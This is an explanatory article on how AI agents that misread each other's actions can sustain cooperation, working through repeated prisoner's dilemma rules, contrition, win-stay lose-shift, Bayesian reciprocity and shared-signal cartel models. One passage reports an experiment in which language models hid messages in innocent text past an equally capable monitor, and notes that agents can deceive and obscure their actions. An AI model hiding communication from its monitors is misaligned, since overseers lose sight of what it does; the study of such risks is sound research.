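# Cooperation among AI agents that misperceive each other's actions, and what verification adds

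## What is cooperation between AI agents, and what does it mean to misperceive an action?

AI agents are programs, most of them running on large language models, that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some tasks involve dealing with agents that work for somebody else. Two agents cooperate when each gives something up to help the other and both end up better off than if neither had done so. If they deal with each other repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the other did before, and this can be enough to keep cooperation going without a court or a supervisor. This works only as far as each agent can tell what the other did.

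Suppose two software companies have their agents trade work every week. Company A's agent writes data-processing code for company B, and B's agent writes tests for A. Careful work takes a lot of computing time, while careless work takes almost none and looks much the same at handover. Both agents deliver careful work for twenty weeks. In week twenty-one, A's code crashes on B's machines because the two companies no longer run the same version of a library. A's agent worked as carefully as before, but B's agent sees only the crash, and careless code would have crashed in the same way. If B's agent responds with a week of careless tests, A's agent has good reason to see that as an unprovoked defection.

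### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Game theorists model such exchanges with the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent either cooperates (works carefully) or defects (works carelessly), without knowing the other's choice for that week. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have standard names: the temptation T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R = 3 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) separates two motives for defecting in such games. Greed is T − R, here 2, and fear is P − S, here 1. He also requires that 2R exceed T + S. Here 6 exceeds 5, so two agents that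 took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 each a week, less than the 3 they would each get by always cooperating.

If the agents meet only once, A's agent does better by defecting whatever B's agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B's agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B's agent defects. The same holds for B's agent. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Each agent gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

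Repetition changes this because an agent's move in one round can affect its payoff in later rounds. The discount factor, δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the current one. It can also stand for the chance that the relationship continues after each round, so with δ = 0.9 the agents expect ten rounds on average. The open end matters because if both agents knew which round was the last, they would defect in it, would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first.

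Now let both agents follow the harshest trigger strategy: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Game theorists call it grim trigger. Assume for the moment that each sees exactly what the other did. To compare streams of payoffs it helps to convert them into a per-round average, as Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, does in his Stanford lecture notes, by summing the discounted payoffs and multiplying by 1 − δ. An agent that always cooperates then averages 3. An agent that defects now collects 5 once and 1 in every later round, an average of 5(1 − δ) + 1δ. Cooperation holds if

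3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2.

With letters in place of numbers, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

At δ = 0.9 a defector averages 1.4 and would have earned far more by cooperating. At δ = 0.4 it averages 3.4, and cooperation breaks down. Textbooks often rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives 1, mutual defection 0 and temptation 1 + g, as Wolitzky (2024) does in his MIT lectures, *Topics in Repeated Games*. The same threshold is then g/(1 + g), and the payoffs here correspond to g = 1.

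The sucker's payoff, S, does not appear in the condition. Under perfect observation, no agent that follows grim trigger is exploited twice, so S never enters the defector's calculation. S matters once the agents can disagree about whether punishment has begun.

The threat of permanent defection is believable because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation on its own. For the same reason, permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium at every δ. When the condition holds, a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the agents may not find it. The condition also assumes that agents pursue their payoffs consistently. Clifton warns that systems with humans in the loop, or systems produced by opaque training, may instead follow heuristics that no simple payoff captures. Calling behavior "cooperation" also does not imply approval of it. One of Levin's standard examples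 is a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices up, which their customers would prefer they stopped doing.

### Execution errors and perception errors

Grim trigger needs defections to be visible with certainty, as Clifton points out. Two different things can go wrong.

An execution error, also called an "implementation error", occurs when an agent does something other than what it intended and both sides see what it did. A perception error, or misperception, occurs when an agent acts as it intended but the other misreads the action. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015), a survey, gives an example of each in a network whose nodes forward each other's data packets. A relay node makes a perception error if it misjudges what another node did, and an execution error if it decides to forward a packet but fails because of interference.

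Current work on reputation makes the same distinction. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) covers both agents that intend to cooperate but lack the resources and agents whose cooperation others mistake for defection. In its model, only attempts to cooperate can fail, so an agent that always intends to cooperate and has a 5% execution error rate cooperates 95% of the time. The paper analyzes one strict social norm, under which helping someone in bad standing harms the helper's own standing. As the error rates rise, the benefit of cooperation must increase relative to its cost for the norm to remain stable.

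Both kinds of error do damage, but only a perception error leaves the agents with different records of what happened. After an execution error, the agent that slipped knows it did, expects a reaction, and can make amends. After the perception error in the example, A's agent has a record of twenty-one careful deliveries, while B's agent has a record of twenty careful ones and a careless one. If B's agent retaliates, A's agent does not know why.

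Which label fits can depend on how the action is defined. If the action is "work carefully", week twenty-one was a perception error. If it is "deliver code that runs on B's machines", A's agent failed to carry out its intention, and both sides could see that it had failed. The theory starts from actions that are already defined, but people who apply it to software have to choose the definition.

In the standard models, B's agent can't use its own payoff to work out whether A cooperated. In Levin's set-up, an agent's payoff in a given round depends only on its own action and the signal it sees, so the payoff adds no information beyond the signal. The figures in the payoff table are averages over signals. Suppose the signal is wrong 10% of the time, and a cooperating agent receives 3.375 after a good signal and −0.375 after a bad one. Its average payoff is then 0.9 × 3.375 − 0.1 × 0.375 = 3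 against a cooperator and 0.1 × 3.375 − 0.9 × 0.375 = 0 against a defector, as in the table. This set-up matches the code example fairly well, since a crash is equally bad for B whatever caused it.

### Perfect, public and private monitoring

Monitoring is the information an agent routinely receives about another agent's actions. The theory distinguishes three kinds of monitoring, and the prospects for cooperation differ a good deal between them.

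Under perfect monitoring, each agent sees the other's actual action. The closest equivalent in software is a complete log of every step an agent took, which both sides can read and neither can alter. Levin treats perfect monitoring as the special case in which the signal and the action coincide.

With imperfect public monitoring, all agents see the same unreliable signal. Suppose the companies run every delivery of code through an automated test suite and both agents see the result. Careful code sometimes fails and careless code sometimes passes, so the result does not prove whether the code was written carefully. But each agent knows that the other has seen the same result, so they can at least agree on when a punishment starts and ends.

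Private monitoring removes that shared reference point, because each agent gets its own unreliable signal and does not see the other's. Agents are in this situation when each reads the other's messages and judges for itself whether the other is doing its share. Wolitzky's examples from economics are a firm that suspects secret price cuts but sees only its own sales, and an employer who assesses a worker's output subjectively. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the mathematical difficulty of the private case to the players' lack of common information.

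*Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player receives a private signal, good or bad. It assigns one probability to an error by a particular player alone and another to an error by both. If each agent misreads 5% of rounds and the errors are independent, both misread together in only 0.25% of rounds, while exactly one misreads in 9.5%. In that 9.5%, one agent is wrong about what the other did, and the other has no sign of the mistake. Errors need not be independent. Two agents that run the same tests on similar machines will mostly err together, and Wolitzky calls monitoring "almost public" when signals are that closely correlated.

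An agent or its operator may have access to the agent's hidden reasoning, the working-out that a language model produces before it acts, but the counterpart usually does not. Even from a perfect record of actions, B's agent could not tell whether a bad delivery came from a decision to save effort or from an honest mistake.

### Why software agents do not see each other clearly

The common ways of connecting agents with different owners hide most of each agent's steps from the others, even though a program could in principle log every step it takes. A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open protocol that agents from different vendors use to hand each other tasks. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* lists among its design principles that agents should be able to collaborate without sharing memory, tools or context. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the agent at the other end as opaque.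 A client gets a card stating who the agent is and what it can do, an identifier for the task, updates on the task's state, messages and the finished product. It does not get the other agent's model, memory, tools or internal plan.

When a task reaches its final state with a file attached, B's agent thus knows that A's agent delivered something, but it can only infer how much care went into the file.

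Companies have good reason to build agents this way, since they do not want to expose their prompts, customer data or methods to a trading partner, let alone a competitor. But this leaves outsiders with little information about the agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect that agents may by default earn little trust from humans or from one another, because they can persuade, deceive and obscure what they do, and because their deployers can run them remotely and create or delete them easily. They add that deployers also need monitoring, since a company might claim to run one kind of agent while running another.

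More logging helps only up to a point. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which one language model had to pass a hidden message to another in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18%, and the much older GPT-2 never. These models are well out of date and the task was artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the experiment does show that two agents can communicate something that isn't apparent from a full transcript of their messages.

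The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, a call for research proposals, identifies information asymmetries as a major cause of failed cooperation. It suggests that because AI agents are software, they might overcome these asymmetries in ways that humans cannot, for instance by letting each other read their source code.

### Monitoring and verification

Verification is a further step that establishes whether a particular claim about an agent is true, and it usually takes extra resources. Agents receive monitoring information in the ordinary course of dealing with each other, without seeking it, but somebody has to decide to verify. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a used car, whose condition the seller knows. The buyer cannot simply take the seller's word, but a third-party inspector can settle the matter for a fee. In week twenty-one, B's agent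 could do something similar by rebuilding A's code with the library version that A used. If the code then runs, the crash is no longer evidence of carelessness.

That would verify an action. An agent might instead want to verify the other's decision rule (also called its policy), the program, model or strategy that determines what it does in each situation. "A's agent ran its full set of checks in week twenty-one" describes an action. "A's agent runs its full set of checks on every job for company B" describes a decision rule, and if true it covers next week as well. An agent that delivers honestly may be following a rule of exploiting the customer as soon as the stakes rise, and an agent with a faultless rule can still botch a job.

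An agent that knows another agent's decision rule for certain can still be wrong about its action. Clifton imagines two robots that play the prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons after reading each other's source code. Somebody must also verify that the program's output actually moves the robot's finger, because otherwise the code could output "cooperate" while the robot defects. Hammond and colleagues also distinguish between observing an agent's actions and inspecting its code. Monitoring and reputation show what an agent has done, whereas reading its code or running it on test inputs could help predict what it will do. As of 2025, they considered mutual transparency of code promising in theory but so far without practical applications.

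### Who raised the question for AI

The theory of repeated games is decades old and mostly concerns firms and people. Clifton brought this problem to AI safety in January 2020, in a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studied how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. In one of the agenda's sketches, two learning agents agree on a joint policy and punish departures from it. To do so, each agent needs a rule for deciding when to stop cooperating, which Clifton calls a switching rule.

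An agent can decide when to switch to punishment by comparing the other agent's actions with the agreed policy, if it can see those actions. If it can't, it can watch its own rewards and switch when their average falls too far below what cooperation should yield. With the payoffs above and a threshold of 2.8, nine rounds paying 3 and one paying 0 would trigger punishment because they average 2.7, while nineteen rounds paying 3 and one paying 0 would not because they average 2.85. Or the agent can train a model to estimate the probability that its counterpart is cooperating. Clifton calls grim trigger an extremely dangerous way to respond to any such judgment and suggests more forgiving policies like tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move. He lists how cooperation deteriorates as agents see less of each other's actions as an open question.

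Five years later, Hammond and colleagues treated the problem more broadly in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They sort failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, where cooperation is unwelcome. Of the seven risk factors they name, two bear directly on misperceived actions. One is information asymmetry, where agents know different things that matter to a joint decision. When such asymmetries prevent a bargain, they argue, it is because agents have reasons to withhold or distort what they know, so more capable agents will not necessarily do better. The other is commitment and trust. Joint plans fail when one agent cannot rely on another to do its part, whether because of the other agent's incentives or its incompetence.

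## What does one misread move do to reciprocating agents, and which rules recover from it?

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won. An agent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. It forgives a defection as soon as the other agent cooperates again. But if two agents both play tit-for-tat and one misreads the other's cooperation as defection, it retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting until one of them misreads another move.

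### How tit-for-tat breaks down

Suppose both companies' agents play tit-for-tat, B's agent takes the crash in week twenty-one for careless work, and neither agent misreads anything after that.

| Week | A's agent | B's agent | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | cooperates (misread) | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 22 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 23 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
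| 24 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 25 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |

From week twenty-three on, each agent defects only in response to a real defection the week before. Both follow their rule correctly, and each averages 2.5 instead of 3 as long as neither makes another mistake.

A second misreading breaks the alternation, but it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. If A's agent misreads B's defection in week twenty-two as cooperation, both cooperate in week twenty-three. If B's agent instead misreads A's cooperation that week as defection, both defect in week twenty-three and keep defecting until one of them misreads another move.

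The long-run average follows from a short calculation. Let c be the chance that an agent cooperates in a given round, and let each agent misread the other's move with probability ε. The other agent cooperates in the next round if it sees cooperation, so in the long run c has to satisfy

c = (1 − ε)c + ε(1 − c).

The only solution is c = 1/2 for every error rate above zero. Because the two agents' errors are independent, their moves in a given round are independent too, and each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) derives the same formula for tit-for-tat players who make execution errors.

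The error rate affects only how fast the chance that an agent cooperates falls toward 50%. At a 5% error rate, it falls from 100% to 67% after ten rounds and to 56% after twenty. Agents with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 put more weight on the early rounds, when cooperation is more common, and their discounted payoff averages 2.68 per round.

At this error rate, an agent does better against tit-for-tat by always cooperating. It then suffers a defection only when the other agent misreads it, and averages 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. The tit-for-tat agent averages 3.10 because it occasionally defects and the cooperator doesn't retaliate. Without errors, tit-for-tat keeps the two agents' long-run averages equal whatever the other agent does. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) notes that the rule generally loses this property when there are observation errors.

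Two agents playing grim trigger do even worse. With a 5% error rate, both read each other correctly in 0.95² = 90.25% of rounds, so the first misreading comes after an average of 1/0.0975 ≈ 10.3 rounds. Half of all pairs reach it within seven rounds. The agent that misread its partner then defects for good, the partner soon notices and defects too, and both earn 1 a round from then on.

### Forgiving some defections at random

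One remedy is to let some defections pass. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it ignores a single misreading. But other agents can exploit this predictable leniency. If nobody misreads a move, an agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating is never punished and averages 4 per round, while its victim averages 1.5. Making the leniency random is one way to address this, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains.

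Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but answers defection with defection only some of the time. Boerlijst and colleagues credit the idea to Molander (1985) and to Nowak and Sigmund (1992), and describe a version that forgives one defection in three. Under that version, B's agent would retaliate in week twenty-two with probability 2/3. If it did, A's agent would retaliate in week twenty-three with probability 2/3, and so on. The retaliation has a 30% chance of lasting at least three steps, and one misreading causes two defections on average.

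At a 5% error rate, an agent that has just cooperated meets cooperation in the next round with probability 0.95 + 0.05/3 = 0.967. After a defection the figure is 0.05 + 0.95/3 = 0.367, because the other agent may misread the defection or forgive it. The long-run rate of cooperation solves

c = 0.967c + 0.367(1 − c),

which gives c = 0.917. Both agents cooperate in 84.0% of rounds, exactly one does in 15.3%, and neither does in 0.7%. The average payoff is 3 × 0.840 + 2.5 × 0.153 + 1 × 0.007 = 2.91, which recovers almost nine tenths of what tit-for-tat lost.

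The rule is weak against an agent that alternates between defection and cooperation. Each time the alternating agent defects, it has just cooperated, so the generous agent cooperates 96.7% of the time and the alternating agent averages 4.87. Each time it cooperates, it has just defected, and it averages 1.10. Its overall average is 2.98, more than the 2.91 that two generous agents average against each other.

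Without errors, the alternating agent would earn 3, the same as steady cooperation. With these payoffs, even an agent that sees every move correctly can therefore forgive at most one in three defections before alternating earns more than cooperating. Misperception lowers this limit, because an agent that misses some defections already forgives them unintentionally. The alternating agent's advantage also grows as errors become more common. At a 10% error rate, two generous agents earn 2.84 and the alternating agent earns 2.97.

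Forgiving one perceived defection in four instead closes the gap at a 5% error rate. The alternating agent then earns 2.86 and two generous agents earn 2.87. But an agent that always cooperates earns 2.89 against generous agents, because it never prolongs a cycle of retaliation. *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors* (Boyd and Mathew, 2021) describes how, in a population where agents copy the highest-earning strategy, unconditional cooperators replace the generous agents and defectors then spread among the unconditional cooperators.

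### Contrition

An agent that knows it defected by mistake can accept one round of retaliation without defecting in return. Contrite tit-for-tat, which Boerlijst and colleagues trace to a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden, makes this a rule by giving each agent a good or bad standing. An agent that cooperates is in good standing, and one that defects falls into bad standing unless the defection was justified. A defection is justified if the agent was in good standing and the other agent was not. A contrite agent defects only when it has that justification.

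This rule works very well for execution errors. Suppose A's agent delivers careless work by mistake in week twenty-one, and both sides see it. A's agent is now in bad standing. In week twenty-two it cooperates while B's agent defects, and B's agent keeps its good standing because the defection was justified. In week twenty-three both cooperate again. Sugden showed that if such mistakes are rare, an agent with a contrite partner always does worse by departing from the rule than by following it.

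*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared contrition with generosity in tournaments and simulations. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to noise, but contrition was even better at restoring cooperation quickly with players that had. The only noise tested was errors in carrying out a move.

The next table shows what happens if A's agent did nothing wrong in week twenty-one but B's agent misread its move. The last two columns show which agent is in bad standing after each week, first on A's record and then on B's.

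| Week | A's agent | B's agent | At fault, on A's record | At fault, on B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | cooperates (misread) | cooperates | nobody | A |
| 22 | cooperates | defects | B | nobody |
| 23 | defects | cooperates | nobody | A |
| 24 | cooperates | defects | B | nobody |

When the only errors are misperceptions, contrite tit-for-tat always plays exactly like plain tit-for-tat and also ends up at 2.25. A contrite agent defects only when its own record justifies it, so by that record it is never in bad standing and never has anything to make up for. Every defection it sees therefore looks unprovoked, and it retaliates every time.

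*Don't Look Back in Anger*, an article on cooperation between parties with conflicting historical narratives, describes the same deadlock in conflicts where each side is convinced of its own innocence. It argues that neither side will apologize because each believes the other owes it an apology. Boerlijst and colleagues tried another rule built on standing, called Remorse, which resumes cooperation only after both agents have done something wrong. It does even worse after a misreading, with an average payoff of (T + S + 2P)/4, or 1.75.

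Contrition would work again if the agents could agree on what happened, even if they were both wrong. Boyd and Mathew use this idea in a model where an agent sometimes defects while believing that it cooperated, and its partner sees the defection correctly. In the code example the partner makes the mistake instead, but the resulting disagreement is the same.

The partner can call in a third party, whose ruling both agents accept. If the third party finds that a defection took place, the accused agent falls into bad standing; otherwise, the agent that complained does. The agent in bad standing then accepts one defection without retaliating, and cooperation resumes even if the ruling was wrong.

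The third party still has to be right more often than chance, because otherwise agents could defect and hope for a favorable ruling. When cooperating gives the other side three times what the cooperator gives up, Boyd and Mathew find that about 75% accuracy is enough if errors are rare and about 80% if they are common.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Agents can also recover from a misreading without working out who was at fault. An agent that plays win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its move after a good payoff (3 or 5) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). It therefore cooperates if it and its partner made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different moves. Nowak and Sigmund argued in 1993 that this rule outperforms tit-for-tat.

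After the misreading in week twenty-one, B's agent thinks the two moves differed and defects in week twenty-two, while A's agent cooperates. The moves now really do differ, and both agents see it, so both defect in week twenty-three. Their moves then match, so both cooperate in week twenty-four. Cooperation returns after two bad weeks because the rule treats a mismatch the same way whichever agent defected, so the agents never need to agree on which of them started it.

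Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly, but at a 5% error rate its average payoff is 2.78, less than the 2.91 of generous tit-for-tat. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the agents' moves match in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of rounds, and each agent cooperates 86% of the time. A feud between generous agents consists mostly of one-sided defections, each of which lowers the pair's total payoff from 6 to 5. Repair under win-stay, lose-shift always includes a round of mutual defection, which lowers the total to 2.

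The rule also does badly against an agent that always defects, because it cooperates every other round. The defector alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1 and averages 3, whatever the error rate, while the agent following the rule averages 0.5.

Boerlijst and colleagues show that win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no other strategy can invade a population that uses it, only if T + δP < R + δR. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, this requires 5 + δ < 3 + 3δ, which no δ below 1 satisfies. A player who defects once gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in the next, which counts for less. If T were 4, the rule would be stable for δ above 1/2.

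Boerlijst and colleagues propose a stricter version, Prudent Pavlov, that returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. The condition becomes T + δP + δ²P < R + δR + δ²R, which holds at δ = 0.9 (6.71 against 8.13). Prudent Pavlov also recovers from a misreading. In the example, B's agent defects alone in week twenty-two, both defect in weeks twenty-three and twenty-four, and both cooperate in week twenty-five. The added protection means one more round of mutual defection after every mistake. A permanent defector can still exploit the rule every third round, but averages only 2.33 a round.

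This table shows long-run average payoffs at a 5% perception error rate, with no execution errors. The first column of figures shows what each agent earns when both use the rule. The other three show what an agent earns against the rule by always defecting, by alternating, or by always cooperating.

| Rule | Both use it | Always defects | Alternates | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, plain or contrite | 2.25 | 1.20 | 2.48 | 2.85 |
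| Generous, forgives 1 in 3 | 2.91 | 2.47 | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| Generous, forgives 1 in 4 | 2.87 | 2.15 | 2.86 | 2.89 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.78 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 1.50 |

In every row, at least one of the three crude alternatives earns more against the rule than the rule earns against itself. So none of these rules is an equilibrium between very patient agents at this error rate, although three of the four come close to full cooperation. The differences are small for the generous rules, and a company might well accept them, but an agent that optimizes its payoff would have a reason to abandon any of the four.

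### Inferring intent from the record

All the rules so far ignore most of what B's agent knows. After twenty careful deliveries, one crash is weak evidence that A's agent has turned careless, and B's agent could take that record into account.

How B's agent should respond to a crash depends on when it happens. Suppose B's agent starts out thinking that A's agent is equally likely to be selfish or trying to cooperate. If it is trying to cooperate, its work looks careful 95% of the time; if it is selfish, 5% of the time. Each careful-looking delivery then multiplies the odds in favor of cooperation by 19, and each careless-looking one divides them by 19. If the first delivery crashes, the probability that A's agent is trying to cooperate drops to 5%. If the crash comes after two good deliveries, the probability is still 95%, and after twenty it hardly moves.

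*Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) presents a tournament program built on this idea, the Derived Belief Strategy. The program keeps a short list of rules that describe how the other player has recently behaved, such as "cooperates after we both cooperated". When a rule has held without exception, the program treats it as fixed. If the other player then breaks the rule, the program acts as if it still held and monitors the next few rounds instead of retaliating immediately. If the odd behavior stops, the program treats it as noise, and if it continues, the program revises the rule.

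In week twenty-one, B's agent would thus keep working carefully and check whether the deliveries in the following weeks ran. If A's agent really had turned careless, this delay would lose B's agent a few points before it responded. Au and Nau consider the delay worthwhile because they found it hard to re-establish cooperation after a slide into mutual defection.

Nine versions of the program competed in the noisy category of a 2005 competition with 165 entries and a 10% error rate. All nine finished in the top 25, seven of them in the top ten, and the best came third. The two programs above it each had up to nineteen other entries deliberately feeding them points. It helped that many of the other entrants followed simple, predictable rules, because the method needs a partner whose normal behavior is regular enough for a deviation to stand out.

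Au and Nau class the competition's noise as execution errors rather than misperceptions, because the wrong move counted toward the score. But the player whose move was changed was not told. Its own record showed cooperation while its partner's showed defection, much as after a perception error. The result is therefore more relevant to misperceiving agents than one would expect from the term "execution errors".

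A partner can exploit a program that excuses isolated defections. If B's agent treated every isolated defection as noise, A's agent could defect once every ten weeks and average 3.2, leaving B's agent with 2.7. B's agent could detect this by counting defections, which would appear more often than the known error rate explains, but with a 5% error rate it would need a long record to be sure.

The two-possibility calculation has a related gap, since it leaves out an agent that works carefully for twenty weeks in order to cheat in the twenty-first. Such an agent is neither cooperative nor selfish as defined there, and its good record would protect it.

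Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, turned inference of this kind into a general strategy called the Bayesian Reciprocator. This agent values its own payoff plus the other agent's payoff, weighted by the probability that the other agent is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. If it is certain of that, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3 = 6 to it, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 + 0 = 5. If it is certain that the other agent is selfish, it counts only its own payoff, so cooperation is worth 3 and defection 5, and it defects. The probability starts at one half, and the agent updates it after each move by Bayes' rule, allowing for the possibility that the move was an accident.

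The agent also has to judge why the other one defected, since a justified retaliation should not count as selfishness. To do so, it must estimate what the other agent believes about it, which depends on what the other agent thinks the first one believes, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues end this regress by assuming that both agents know they have seen the same events. Each can then work out the other's beliefs from their shared history.

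In simulated populations of ten agents, where more successful types spread, the Bayesian Reciprocator beat purely selfish agents in nine-round games at execution error rates of up to 30%. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that simple cooperative rules, including generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, broke down completely at error rates above 10%.

Perception errors did much more damage than execution errors when Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested both in a setting where agents met only once but everybody watched every encounter. Cooperation survived execution error rates above 20%, but selfish agents took over once the perception error rate reached 7.5%. The agents assume they share a history, which is false once they misread events. Each agent then works out what the other must believe from events the other may not have seen, and neither has any sign that something is wrong.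 The experiment involved reputation among many agents, so the 7.5% threshold does not carry over directly to two agents dealing with each other in private.

### Longer memories and evolution

Rules that keep a running count fall between the simple rules and full inference. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called CORE. The agent counts rounds in which both sides made the same move, up to a threshold, and cooperates only when the count is at the threshold. A mismatch at the threshold resets the count to zero, while a mismatch below it lowers the count by one. With a threshold of one, CORE is identical to win-stay, lose-shift after the opening round.

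Zhang and colleagues analyze only execution errors, but a single misreading is easy to trace. With a threshold of three, B's agent sees a mismatch in week twenty-one and resets its count, while A's agent stays at three. In week twenty-two A's agent cooperates and B's defects, so A's agent resets too. With both counts at zero, the agents defect for three weeks, which raises the counts to three, and they cooperate again in week twenty-six.

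In the game that Zhang and colleagues study, an agent that cooperates loses c and gives the other agent b. CORE is an equilibrium if the threshold is at least c/(b − c), so if b is 1.2 times c, the threshold has to be at least five. Raising the threshold deters defection better, but each mistake then does more harm and the rate of cooperation falls.

They found that two CORE agents with different thresholds still cooperate at high rates, which matters when different companies build the agents. An older family of rules, under which an agent cooperates only if both agents' moves matched in each of the last k rounds, fails almost entirely when the two agents use different values of k.

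Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule called CURE, which counts both agents' defections and defects only when the other agent's count exceeds its own by more than a set margin. It recovers quickly from execution errors and slightly outperformed CORE one on one. Perception errors, though, make such counts drift from the true totals.

Each time an agent misreads cooperation as defection, it adds a grievance that the other agent is unaware of and that later cooperation does not remove. Only the opposite mistake, reading a defection as cooperation, cancels it. When both mistakes are equally likely per move, the two tallies settle only where the agents defect as often as they cooperate. The agents cooperate far more at first than under tit-for-tat, because the margin absorbs the first few errors, but over a long enough relationship they too fall to 50% cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift and CORE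 avoid this decline because their resets erase the effects of past errors.

The 2016 paper on anti-tit-for-tat combines tit-for-tat with its opposite to get a similar effect without randomness or counting. The resulting fixed rule corrects errors, and no partner can exploit it repeatedly. The paper's main results also don't cover perception errors.

A rule that repairs mistakes is of little use if agents never adopt it. Researchers study adoption with evolutionary simulations, in which strategies that score well spread and random variants occasionally appear. Boerlijst and colleagues started 100 simulations from a population of permanent defectors, with a temptation payoff of 5.5 and errors in one move out of a thousand. Contrite tit-for-tat or its close relatives took over in 79 of them, and Remorse or its relatives took over in the other 21. These simulations included only execution errors.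 Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that contrite tit-for-tat cannot persist once perception errors are added, so designers can learn little from this result about agents that misread each other.

In more recent simulations, frequent errors also undermine cooperation. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), a strategy that always forgives does best when agents take turns, but populations become much less likely to reach cooperation as errors increase. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that execution errors weaken the evolutionary advantage of cooperation for several classes of strategy, and that longer memory does not change this.

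*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) reports the most optimistic result. In earlier simulations, populations often cycled between cooperation and defection, or cooperated only when it meant giving up little. Nowak found that populations of 1,000 with a high rate of random variation reached full cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma he tried in which steady cooperation pays best. When agents could remember two rounds, the winning strategies cooperated by default and corrected mistakes.

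In his explanation, cooperation usually collapses because reciprocators gradually become too lenient and defectors then exploit them. In a large population, constant variation keeps many strategies in play, which slows the drift toward leniency. But his agents always see each other's moves correctly, and in most of his simulations only one move in 10,000 is unintended, which is 500 times rarer than the 5% in the examples above.

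## Can cooperation last when both agents see the same unreliable signal?

Agents that see the same signal can coordinate their punishments even when the signal is wrong. According to Sugaya (2011), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, this coordination makes cooperation possible under public monitoring, and its absence is the main difficulty with private signals. A shared signal still produces false alarms, and the agents have to punish each other after at least some of them.

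### Price wars in which nobody cheated

The standard model of this problem, from Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), is a cartel whose firms agree to restrict their output to keep the price high. Each firm knows only its own output. All of them see the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand that nobody observes. When the price falls, a firm can't tell whether demand was weak or a rival produced too much.

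The firms therefore choose a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces its restricted share. When the price drops below it, they all produce what they would without an agreement for a fixed number of periods, then return to the restricted output. A firm that overproduces earns more in that period but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

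No firm ever overproduces in this equilibrium, so every price war results from weak demand, and all the firms know it. Green and Porter argue that the firms still can't ignore the low price, because then overproducing would carry no risk and each firm would start doing it. Once a price war has begun, no firm gains by restricting its output alone. This argument is less convincing for agents that can talk to each other, because after every false alarm both would gain by agreeing to skip the punishment just this once.

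Green and Porter think the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fits the model. In their example, which uses numbers close to Porter's estimates for that industry, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars. In this model price wars keep a cartel together, although economists had often taken them as a sign that it was collapsing.

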